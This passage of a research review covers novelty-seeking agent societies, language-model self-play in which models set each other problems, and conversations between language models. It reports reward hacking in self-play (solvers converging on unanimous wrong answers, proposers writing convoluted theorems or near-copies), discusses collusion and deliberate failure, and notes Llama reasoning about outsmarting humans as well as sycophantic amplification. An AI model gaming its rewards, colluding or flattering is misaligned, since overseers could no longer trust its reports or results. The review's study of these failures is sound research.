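Dividing by σ makes scores comparable between agents with different memories, but it can produce odd rankings. If the 15 distances average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the score is 5. If they average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the score is 10, so an image five times closer to what is in the agent's memory counts as twice as novel.

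The system then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest percentiles of the society's latest 10,000 scores. This can make escalation hard to detect. If everyone's images scored higher and higher on the raw measure, those percentiles would rise too, and the rescaled scores would hardly change.

The sharing rules are relative as well. An agent sends out a new image if its interest in the image is in the top fifth of the society's recent self-ratings. The image goes to 1, 5 or 25 random recipients, depending on the condition. A recipient accepts it into the domain if its own interest in the image is in the top fifth of recent ratings of received images. Roughly a fifth of new images are therefore sent and roughly a fifth of deliveries accepted, whatever the agents make, so it is more informative to look at which agents' images are accepted.

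Motz and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations of population size and number of recipients five times, for 2,500 steps per run. Agents that preferred mild novelty sent the most images and had the lowest acceptance rates. Agents that preferred strong novelty sent far fewer images, but recipients accepted these several times as often. The agents that preferred mild novelty still had more images accepted in total because they sent so many. With invented numbers, an agent that sends 4,000 images at a 5% acceptance rate has 200 accepted, while one that sends 500 at 25% has 125 accepted. The pattern held throughout, except that with 100 agents and five recipients, a small group of senders that preferred mild novelty had a noticeably higher acceptance rate than the rest.

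The image generator causes the difference in volume. It combines an agent's current image with one from its memory, so the new images typically score only 0.3 to 0.35 for novelty, well below the average preference of 0.5. Agents that prefer mild novelty therefore approve of their own images much more often.

The difference in acceptance is harder to explain. Motz and colleagues attribute it to the broad range of images that the prolific agents send, many of which recipients reject. But the interest curve alone would not make agents favour the rarer, stranger images. An agent that prefers 0.5 is slightly more interested in an image at 0.3 than in one at 0.7, as the table above shows. An image's novelty to its maker can differ from its novelty to a recipient, though, so settling the matter would require comparing the two for individual deliveries.

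Most accepted images passed between senders and recipients with preferences near 0.33. The society's shared output settled around what the generator could easily produce rather than the average preference. A generator with a wider range would probably shift that point, as Motz and colleagues also expect.

Because an agent's memory is limited, it can forget an old style and later find it novel again. In the condition with 25 recipients, an agent receives about five images per step and makes one, so it replaces its 1,000 memories roughly every 170 steps, or 15 times in a run. A society could therefore keep its members interested indefinitely by cycling through the same styles. Motz and colleagues did not track styles over time, so it is unclear from their results whether the societies did this or kept inventing new styles.

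### Vetoes, votes and exhausted novelty

Linkola, Takala and Toivonen (2016), in *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped the Wundt curve. Their agents always prefer the most novel image, but they have limited resources and must agree on what enters the domain. They make spirographs, the looping patterns drawn by a pen set in a gear that rolls around another gear. The society can examine 256 designs per round and remember 512 images, and the agents split both limits equally.

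In each round, an agent examines several designs similar to its last one and picks the one furthest from anything it remembers. If that design is still too familiar, the agent withholds it, which Linkola and colleagues call self-criticism. Any other agent can then veto a published image that is too close to something in its own memory. The society chooses the remaining image with the highest average novelty and adds it to the domain. Each agent also copies a few domain images into its memory, replacing its oldest ones.

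The veto in effect pools the agents' memories. An image survives only if no agent remembers anything too similar, so 16 agents that each remember 32 images act like one critic that remembers up to 512. If each agent's memory were a fixed size, adding agents would make the society stricter without making any individual agent stricter. In the experiments, the society's total memory was fixed instead, but larger societies still rejected more images.

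Linkola and colleagues ran each society until the domain held 200 images, then measured how far each image was from the nearest earlier one. This distance averaged between 3.5 and 3.9 for societies of two or more agents, compared with 1.14 for 200 randomly chosen spirographs. The number of rounds needed to reach 200 images fell as the society grew to about four agents, then rose as vetoes became more common. Vetoes raised novelty much more than self-criticism did, but self-criticism was still useful because it left the society with fewer images to judge.

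The experiments also show how a society can run out of novelty. By this measure, two spirographs can differ by at most about 4.5. When the researchers raised the veto threshold to 3.84, only one image survived every two rounds on average, and the number of rounds needed to fill the domain rose sharply. The agents searched as hard as before, but few designs were different enough from all the remembered ones. A test with agents that searched for different colours in a picture produced a similar turning point, so the effect is not limited to spirographs.

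### When tastes can move

In all these societies the designers fixed the agents' tastes, so no agent could start preferring more novelty because of what others made. Hantula and Linkola (2018), in *Towards Goal-aware Collaboration in Artistic Agent Societies*, gave 16 image makers tastes that could change. Half aimed for a certain level of colour entropy, which measures how varied an image's colours are, and half for a certain fractal dimension, which is higher for more intricate patterns. The agents worked alone and in pairs on alternate steps.

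An agent became more inclined to change its target the longer it kept the same one, especially if it was failing to make good images or if others were making similar ones. When it changed, it ruled out targets that its memory or its peers already covered and picked the remaining one with the best prospects for collaboration.

When agents could jump to any target, the society moved together, even though these rules should have spread the agents out. The entropy agents swung back and forth between distant targets, and the fractal-dimension agents crowded together at the complex end of their range. On average, 4.3 of these agents shared the same narrow band of targets, compared with 1.2 when targets changed at random.

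Hantula and Linkola found that the crowding had a simpler cause than the escalation towards complexity it resembles. Almost all the images the entropy agents made, whatever their targets, looked highly complex to the other group, which drew that group to the same few targets. The agents also kept no record of their own past targets, so they could return to the same ones repeatedly. When the researchers made agents favour targets close to their current ones, the society spread out more and its tastes drifted steadily.

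The society that moved in a pack did best by the agents' own measures. Its agents agreed on a joint image in 95.4% of attempts, compared with 93.4% for similar agents with randomly changing targets, and the images they made alone had an average novelty of 0.595, compared with 0.532. Some of that extra novelty probably came from the shift to complex images, which tend to differ more from each other. Hantula and Linkola still prefer the slower version for a broad search, because agents that change their tastes drastically may not be able to use what they have learned.

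## Language models that set each other problems

When language models set each other problems in mathematics or programming, a computer can sometimes check whether an answer is right, whereas the image-making agents had only each other's tastes to go by. In this kind of self-play between language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. The solver earns reward for its answers, and the proposer earns reward for problems that the solver finds hard but possible, much as Alice earned it for goals that Bob reached slowly.

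Developers hope that two models that set each other problems can keep improving after people run out of good training problems to give them. In most experiments so far, the models have improved quickly at first and then plateaued or declined. The results depend heavily on whether anything outside the models checks the problems.

### Problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. As solver, the model is given part of this and, depending on the task, has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python then checks the answer. Researchers call a reward grounded when an outside check like this decides it, rather than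 the learners' own judgement.

Python also screens the problems. A program counts only if it runs without errors, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. Training started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The solver tries each problem several times to determine the proposer's reward, which is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if every attempt fails. The table assumes eight attempts.

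| Correct answers out of 8 | Proposer's reward | Reward without the exception for unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the exception, impossible problems would earn the highest reward, however much the solver improved. They would also be easy to write. The proposer could write a program that scrambles a long number so thoroughly that nobody could recover it, then set the task of finding the original number. Python might well accept this problem, because the program runs and gives the same output every time.

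The exception relies on a small sample of attempts. If the solver's true chance of success is q and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. An impossible problem earns zero, but one that the solver guesses correctly 2% of the time still earns 0.13 on average. With 16 attempts, the peak moves to problems that the solver gets right about 17% of the time, so estimating the success rate more accurately also shifts the highest reward to harder problems.

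Zhao and colleagues evaluated the trained models on standard mathematics and coding tests. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Versions with 3 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. On tests that resembled the training problems, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps.

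Much of the gain may come from practice and little from mutual escalation. When Zhao and colleagues trained a middle-sized general-purpose model only as a solver, its score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training it as a proposer too raised the score to 46.8. The proposer still changed in the solver-only run, because both roles shared one network. Showing the proposer some of its earlier problems and asking for something different made more difference than training it to propose. Without this step, the score was 43.8.

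The team also noticed some worrying reasoning in a version based on Meta's Llama model, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages are weak evidence that self-play produced that aim, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system like this needs human oversight.

### Problems that the solver marks itself

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without a program to check the answers. They started with two copies of one language model and trained them separately. The proposer writes a mathematics problem, and the solver answers it ten times. The most common answer then counts as correct, whether or not it is. If a share p of the answers match it, the proposer earns

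1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. An even split earns 1, seven matching answers out of ten earn 0.6, and unanimity earns nothing. Once the proposer has trained for a few steps, it writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and the solver practises on them, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority.

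This formula measures agreement among the solver's answers, whereas the one in *Absolute Zero* measures the solver's success. The answers can differ because a question is difficult, but also because it is badly worded and has no answer.

The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training. Huang and colleagues also tried using one network for both roles. They used another language model, Gemini, to estimate how often the majority answer was right.

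| Round | Score, two networks | Majority correct | Score, one network | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score was falling by the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. In a separate check with GPT-4o as the judge, the majority's accuracy fell less, from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

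Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its own biases.

The results showed signs of mutual escalation. The first-round solver answered 59% of first-round problems correctly but only 47% of third-round problems. The untrained model scored 48% on the first-round problems, and the third-round solver scored 61%. The proposer was therefore writing harder problems while the solver was getting better, as happened with Alice and Bob and the robot arm. Each set contained 200 problems, so these differences of 12 or 13 points are probably not due to chance. But some of the added difficulty may be spurious, because GPT-4o supplied the answers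 counted as correct, and these may have differed from the solver's on flawed questions.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop for questions that require a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer receives less reward for simple questions, which gives it an incentive to write questions that need longer chains of reasoning.

The proposer may not have to learn at all. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) used a frozen language model to generate and alter problems, and trained only the solver. The problems still adapted to the solver, because its results determined which ones stayed in the pool. In theory, a trained proposer that must stay close to its original behaviour ends up sampling from its original distribution of problems, with extra weight on the rewarding ones. Deng and colleagues aim for that distribution directly. Their method was competitive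 with R-Zero in less than half the training time.

### Seven versions of the loop

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the rewards from the filter that decides which problems the solver trains on. One model with 4 billion parameters was both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. With the filter on, a problem entered the training pool only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any proposal in a readable format could enter.

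The solver gave 16 answers to each problem. Under the grounded reward, an answer earned 1 if it matched Python's output. Under the agreement reward, an answer earned the fraction of the 16 answers that matched it, counting itself. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts. An attempt succeeded if it matched either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

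Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
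| Python's output | Python's output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python's output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python's output | Python's output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Python's output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python's output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(In the last column, the small language's own interpreter takes Python's place.)

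With the filter on, all three versions learned, and the agreement reward did almost as well as the grounded one. Without the filter, all four versions became far worse at Python than the untrained model. Grounded rewards did not prevent this because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displayed a number, so the solver could learn little from having its answer compared with a single output.

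Such programs are impossible in the small language, and there the two versions with a grounded solver stayed close to where they started even without a filter. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and that a language with only unambiguous programs does some of the filtering. Small differences in the last column mean little, because each score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about four percentage points.

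The filter runs every program in Python, which is also a form of grounding. The experiment therefore shows that a solver can learn without anyone marking its answers, but not that the loop can work without an outside check.

### How unanimous wrong answers earn full reward

Suppose a program's true output is 7. Six of the solver's 16 answers are 7, eight are 12, and the other two match no other answer. Under the agreement reward, each 7 earns 6/16 = 0.375, each 12 earns 0.5, and each of the other two earns 0.0625. The average is 0.398. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group average, so the solver will answer 12 more often and 7 less often.

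Once all 16 answers are 12, each earns the full reward of 1. No answer beats the average, so the reward no longer pushes the solver to change its answers. In the unfiltered runs with this reward, the solver's agreement score exceeded its accuracy by about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning its answers were nearly always unanimous and wrong.

The same reward worked with the filter on, presumably because correct reasoning about a clear program leads separate attempts to the same answer, while mistakes tend to differ. When a program is ambiguous, correct reasoning doesn't lead to a single answer.

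In Python, rewarding the proposer according to the true output sped up the collapse, though it might have been expected to slow it. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer's focus on clean, well-structured programs. The solver earns nothing extra for being right, so these clearer problems only help it reach a consensus sooner.

This explanation is less certain than the collapse itself. Pu and colleagues also write that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which seems to count against it. In the small language, the version with the grounded proposer ended with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other. The grounded proposer had no incentive to bring the solver back to the truth, because its reward was 1 minus the success rate, even for problems the solver never got right, and so was highest when every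 answer was wrong.

### A leaky filter and a shortage of problems

In the version where neither role's reward was grounded, Pu and colleagues then let the filter admit a fraction of the problems it should have rejected.

When the filter let through 5% of bad problems, accuracy hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 when the filter let through 20% of bad problems, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. This failure did not show in the average score on a broader mix of test problems, which was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

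Theoretical work on fixed sets of problems predicts that a model can keep learning from a faulty checker as long as the checker does better than chance, as this one did at every leak below 100%. Self-play seems to tolerate less error. A bad problem misleads the solver and also changes what the proposer writes next, so errors can build up.

Introducing a 5% leak after 150 steps with a strict filter did not help either. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict. Some of this difference may be chance variation between runs, since the same leak did almost no harm when present from the start.

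Progress stopped even with a perfect filter. In the fully grounded version, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stagnated. Late in the strict run from the leak experiment, only 0.7% of the 128 proposals per step entered the training pool, or about one usable problem per step.

The main obstacle was that most proposals no longer suited the solver's level, not that they were invalid. A filter that let more proposals through did not increase the share of usable ones until training had already collapsed. The proposer had run out of suitable new programs it could write, even though the number of possible Python programs is unlimited.

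### Difficulty without substance

A proposer can keep the solver's success rate in the rewarding range and still teach the solver very little. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* examines this problem over long training runs in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The aim was to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practice on.

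When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems became artificially complicated. More than 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver received more practice theorems it could prove, but they did not help it prove more of the targets.

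The paper's remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the Guide. This frozen copy of the original model scores each practice theorem for clarity and relevance to the target, and the system multiplies that score by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed similar to the targets in length and form.

The researchers extended the learning curves to estimate how many targets each method would eventually solve. The full method's limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The Guide accounts for little of this, since the estimates were 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1% with caution. Showing the proposer the targets mattered more, since a proposer that never saw them, and had no Guide, produced no improvement over ordinary training. A frozen proposer that did see them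 helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the problems that this proposer could write.

The solver can also break the loop. One training algorithm made the solver's proofs so uniform that the solver solved a given problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) discourages problems that are hard only because they are faulty. The proposer receives a "skill", a package of instructions, examples and executable checks for one type of task. If its problem fails the checks, it receives no reward. Otherwise, its reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. During training, the system revises skills, discards obsolete ones and derives new ones from problems the proposer wrote without a skill.

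The team reports gains of up to 42.9 points on tool-use tests and 12.0 on logic puzzles. These are the largest gains among several models, so they are a poor guide to the typical effect. One check requires the solver's most common answer to match the proposer's, so an error that both make could pass.

### Many questions from a few templates

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that the proposer's questions lost most of their variety between the first and second rounds. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not prevent this because it compares the wording of questions, and the wording kept changing while the questions followed the same few templates.

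Many questions also became too easy. In the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, only 6.4% of the questions proposed in the final round fell within the range of difficulty that R-Zero uses for training. Huang and colleagues had found that the questions got harder, but they examined only those that had passed this filter.

Vocabulary dropout blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary and changes the selection with every batch, so a proposer that relies on one template will repeatedly lose some of the words it needs. After five rounds of ordinary R-Zero, the larger solver's average score was 39.4, barely more than the untrained model's 38.9. When Dineen and colleagues blocked a quarter of the vocabulary, the solver averaged 43.8, and the share of proposals in the useful range rose to 17.6%.

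For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% of the vocabulary raised the score from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking a quarter lowered it to 36.5. Dropout also did not solve the problem of wrong answers. By the last round, the proposer's own answers were correct only about 32–39% of the time, with or without it.

To test whether variety itself helped, the researchers took final-round problems from the larger models, kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a new solver on them. It scored 41.3 after training on problems from the dropout run and 38.2 after training on those from ordinary R-Zero. The more varied problems were therefore better for training, even when the comparison was limited to problems whose answers were probably right.

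Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. Dineen and colleagues summarise it as the claim that self-play stalls when the generated data no longer contain structure the learner can learn. This would cover both main failures, because the solver has nothing new to learn from a template it has mastered and cannot learn anything from a question with an arbitrary answer. Dineen and colleagues measured learnable structure using epiplexity, which Liu and colleagues had also used, and found that it was about 35% higher with dropout.

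### Rewarding what the solver learns

Two problems with the same success rate can differ greatly in what they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer according to the direction in which a problem would push the solver. Let g be the gradient for a proposed problem, a list of numbers showing how the solver's error on it depends on each parameter, and let g_ref be the gradient for some reference problems. If the solver takes a small training step of size η on the proposed problem, its error on the reference problems falls by approximately

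η (g · g_ref),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The proposer earns the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores their lengths and runs from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose the solver gets each of two problems right half the time, so each would earn a reward of 0.5 in *Absolute Zero*. If the reference gradient is (1, 0) and the problems' gradients are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), CompassPlay gives the first problem a reward of 0.6 and the second −0.6. Practising the second problem would make the solver worse at the reference problems.

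In a coding experiment with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero* by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests, averaged over three runs. CompassPlay took more computing time, and when both methods used 69 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), its lead was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 in mathematics, compared with 47.7 for the difficulty reward, which is further evidence that rewarding difficulty adds little by itself.

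In Lean, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the proposer could see, so the proposer could earn a high reward by copying the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 minus the overlap between the proposal and the original, and the share of copies fell below 0.5%.

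With this correction, CompassPlay needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to match the difficulty reward's result after 150 iterations. The final totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 theorems, and each method had only one run. Rewarding the proposer only for differing from the original also stopped the copying, but the solver then proved an average of 7.9 fewer theorems than under the difficulty reward.

All these methods work best where a computer can check the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the loop to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge alongside the proposer and the solver. Because this judge changes along with the other two, it may not offer the protection that Pu and colleagues got from Python, which is a fixed outside check.

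### Which of these rewards resemble curiosity

Unlike the curious Pong player, none of these proposers earns reward for its own surprise. R-Zero's proposer earns reward for the solver's uncertainty, similar to the Explore policy in Adversarial Surprise. It also has a version of the noisy-TV problem, since a question with no definite answer can keep the solver uncertain indefinitely. Absolute Zero's proposer is closer to Alice, because its reward depends on another learner's failures at a task. CompassPlay comes closest to rewarding learning progress, but it only measures progress towards problems that researchers chose or theorems already proved.

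A solver's reward for correct answers is an ordinary extrinsic reward, even if another model wrote the questions. The agreement reward is the opposite of a curiosity reward because it rewards predictable answers, just as *SMiRL* rewarded familiar states.

### Is it collusion?

The unfiltered runs with a grounded proposer and an agreement reward come close to the definition of tacit collusion. By the published formulas, both roles earned nearly full reward, the solver for agreeing and the proposer because the answers were wrong. Meanwhile, accuracy fell to 0.002, contrary to the designers' intent. But, as with the two paddles in the curiosity version of Pong, one network played both roles, so there were no separate learners to collude. This is better called reward hacking, meaning that a learner exploits a flaw in its reward.

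The rewards in *Absolute Zero* give a single network little reason to sacrifice one role for the other, for example by failing on purpose as a solver to earn more as a proposer. On any problem that the solver sometimes gets right, the proposer earns 1 − s and the solver averages s, where s is the solver's success rate, so the total is always 1. Zhao and colleagues also deduct 0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format, which makes the total rise with the success rate. In training, they compare each reward only with others from the same role and type of task, so the network does not directly trade one role's reward against the other's.

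R-Zero has two separate learners, but once more than half of the answers agree, further agreement raises the solver's reward and lowers the proposer's. The version with one shared network also declined sooner than the version with two. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it answers its own questions. If the decline depended on two learners settling into a routine that rewarded both, separating them should not have delayed it.

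The strongest candidate for collusion is the Lean experiment without the Guide, in which the proposer and the solver had separate parameters. The proposer earned reward for its convoluted theorems and the solver earned reward for proving them, but this did little to help with the targets. However, the proposer may have exploited a weak reward while the solver simply proved the theorems it was given. Researchers could test this by freezing the solver. If the proposer still drifted towards long chains of "or", the failure would not depend on the solver adapting, and there would be no reason to call it collusion.

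## Language models left to talk to each other

Proposers and solvers change each other through training, but two finished language models can also simply hold a conversation. While they talk, nobody updates their parameters (also called weights), and neither model receives a reward for novelty or anything else. Each message comes from a fixed rule,

mₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | m₁, …, mₜ),

where m₁ to mₜ are the messages so far and π gives the speaker's probability for every possible reply. The only thing that changes is the text the models read. If such pairs still drift together, then mutual drift needs neither continued learning nor a curiosity reward.

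### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports on the models' abilities and risks, describes conversations of this kind. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a pattern the conversations kept returning to from different starting points, and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

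*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies a figure of over 90% to the whole progression. But Anthropic's system card gives that figure only for the talk of consciousness, and gives no exact share for the spiritual stage.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%, 54 times on average. Some averages are misleading. The spiral emoji, for example, averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total, and five in six contained none.

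The pattern depended on how long the conversation lasted. When the copies could end it themselves, they typically did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but without reaching the spiritual stage. The pattern was also rarer when the model had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the spiritual stage within 50 turns.

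### What later models did instead

Anthropic repeated the experiment for the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The opening instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness and experience | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
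| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, so it was specific to particular models and different training could remove it. The tendency to end in some kind of loop was more persistent. In a few conversations, the models began by inventing a small task to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns, and they then either tried to finish or drifted into repetition.

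The tables of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) and its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on such conversations.

### A gain of 10% per turn

One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each model repeats its partner's leaning slightly more strongly. Language models tend to agree with or flatter whoever they are talking to, a tendency called sycophancy that researchers generally trace to training on human preferences. Two sycophantic models could then push each other further than either would go with a human.

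If 5% of the sentences in the first message express gratitude, and every reply contains a 10% larger share than the message before it, the share after n turns is 5 × 1.1ⁿ per cent. The growth looks harmless at first, but the share passes 87% at turn 30 and must stop growing soon afterwards because it cannot exceed 100%.

The conversations could end the same way without any amplification. Suppose that when there is no task, each model tends towards a style in which 90% of sentences express gratitude, and each reply closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The table compares this explanation with amplification, and also includes a pair in which one model adds 10% and the other removes 10%.

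| How each reply relates to the last message | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models add 10% | 13% | 34% | 87% |
| Both move a tenth of the way to 90% | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| One adds 10%, the other removes 10% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

The explanations in the first two rows predict almost the same final state, so we can't tell which is right from how a conversation ends. Amplification starts slowly and speeds up, while a return to habit starts quickly and slows down. Anthropic's word counts cover whole conversations, so they can't be used to distinguish these patterns.

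A direct test would be to give a model messages with different shares x of grateful sentences and measure the average share f(x) in its replies. Gratitude would grow wherever f(x) is greater than x, and settle at a point where the two are equal if small departures from that point shrink with each reply. Amplification also predicts that f(x) increases with x. A model that replied with the same amount of gratitude whatever it read would be showing a fixed tendency rather than amplifying its partner's gratitude.

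The existing evidence for amplification is indirect. The stages occur in an order that fits amplification, and conversations that ended early lacked the spiritual stage, which also fits, but both would also fit a gradual return to habit. Ko and Geiping call the phenomenon poorly understood and cite an interview with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*.

Another test in the Mythos Preview system card suggests that escalation does not always require a second model. A user repeatedly sent the model "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, Mythos Preview typically began to entertain itself, often with a serial story, and made the performance more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user gave the model nothing to amplify, so it must have been building on its own earlier messages.

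### Separate end points for different models

In a June 2026 study, Ko and Geiping had language models from six developers debate each other. In each debate, two models argued about one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in support and the other opposed. Both received the same kinds of arguments to start from. Some debates were between copies of one model, and others were between different models.

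The researchers turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic so they could compare debates on different subjects. When models debated their own copies, the conversations started close together and moved towards a different region for each model.

The numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. Let W_A be the spread of model A's end points, W_B the spread for its nearest neighbour B, and d the distance between the centres of their regions. Ko and Geiping's separation score works out as

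1 + (W_B + d²) / W_A.

The paper treats scores above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models in its table score between 1.50 and 4.08. But this formula can't give a score below 1. Two models with exactly the same region would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that.

Ko and Geiping's controls provide better evidence. To check whether the assigned sides had produced the regions, they gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant". The conversations still separated by model. They also repeated some debates with three different random seeds, and the debates ended in similar regions each time.

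### An uneven pull

Debates between different models show how much each one moves its partner. Ko and Geiping first took each model's usual end point, which is where it ends up when paired with its own copy. They then measured how far a model moved along the line from its own end point to its partner's, where 0 means no movement along that line and 1 means that it went all the way.

GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with 0.27. Claude Haiku also pulled each partner further than the partner pulled it, though only barely with Qwen 3.5. On average, two models ended 24% closer together after debating each other than after each debated a copy of itself. The results ranged from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which ended 68% closer, to Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended about 1% further apart.

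Chance may account for some of the apparent pull. If a model debated the same topic again, it would probably end somewhere slightly different even if its partner didn't influence it. The formula measures movement from one noisy end point, and the same noise also affects the line to the partner, so random differences count on average as movement towards the partner.

However, changes in style support the idea that the models really influence each other. Another language model scored every message from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for the next model, and its partners began to do this more as well. The habit also appeared in a separate Anthropic experiment with a quite different set-up, where the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Claude Haiku 4.5's exchanges with its own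 copy.

Ko and Geiping also had each model answer a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Neutral discussants settled at a position typical of the model and did not become steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften whichever side they argued, some GPT opposers became more supportive, and Grok stayed strongly supportive. These results are evidence against the idea that models generally amplify each other's opinions, though two models could still amplify each other's tone without changing their opinions.

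### From an opening sentence to a loop

The spiritual conversations involved models trained to be pleasant assistants. In December 2025, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, paired two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, which had learned to continue text but had no further training as assistants. Without any instructions, Mistral Nemo continued an opening sentence, Llama 2 continued Mistral Nemo's text, and they alternated this way for 25 turns of one message each.

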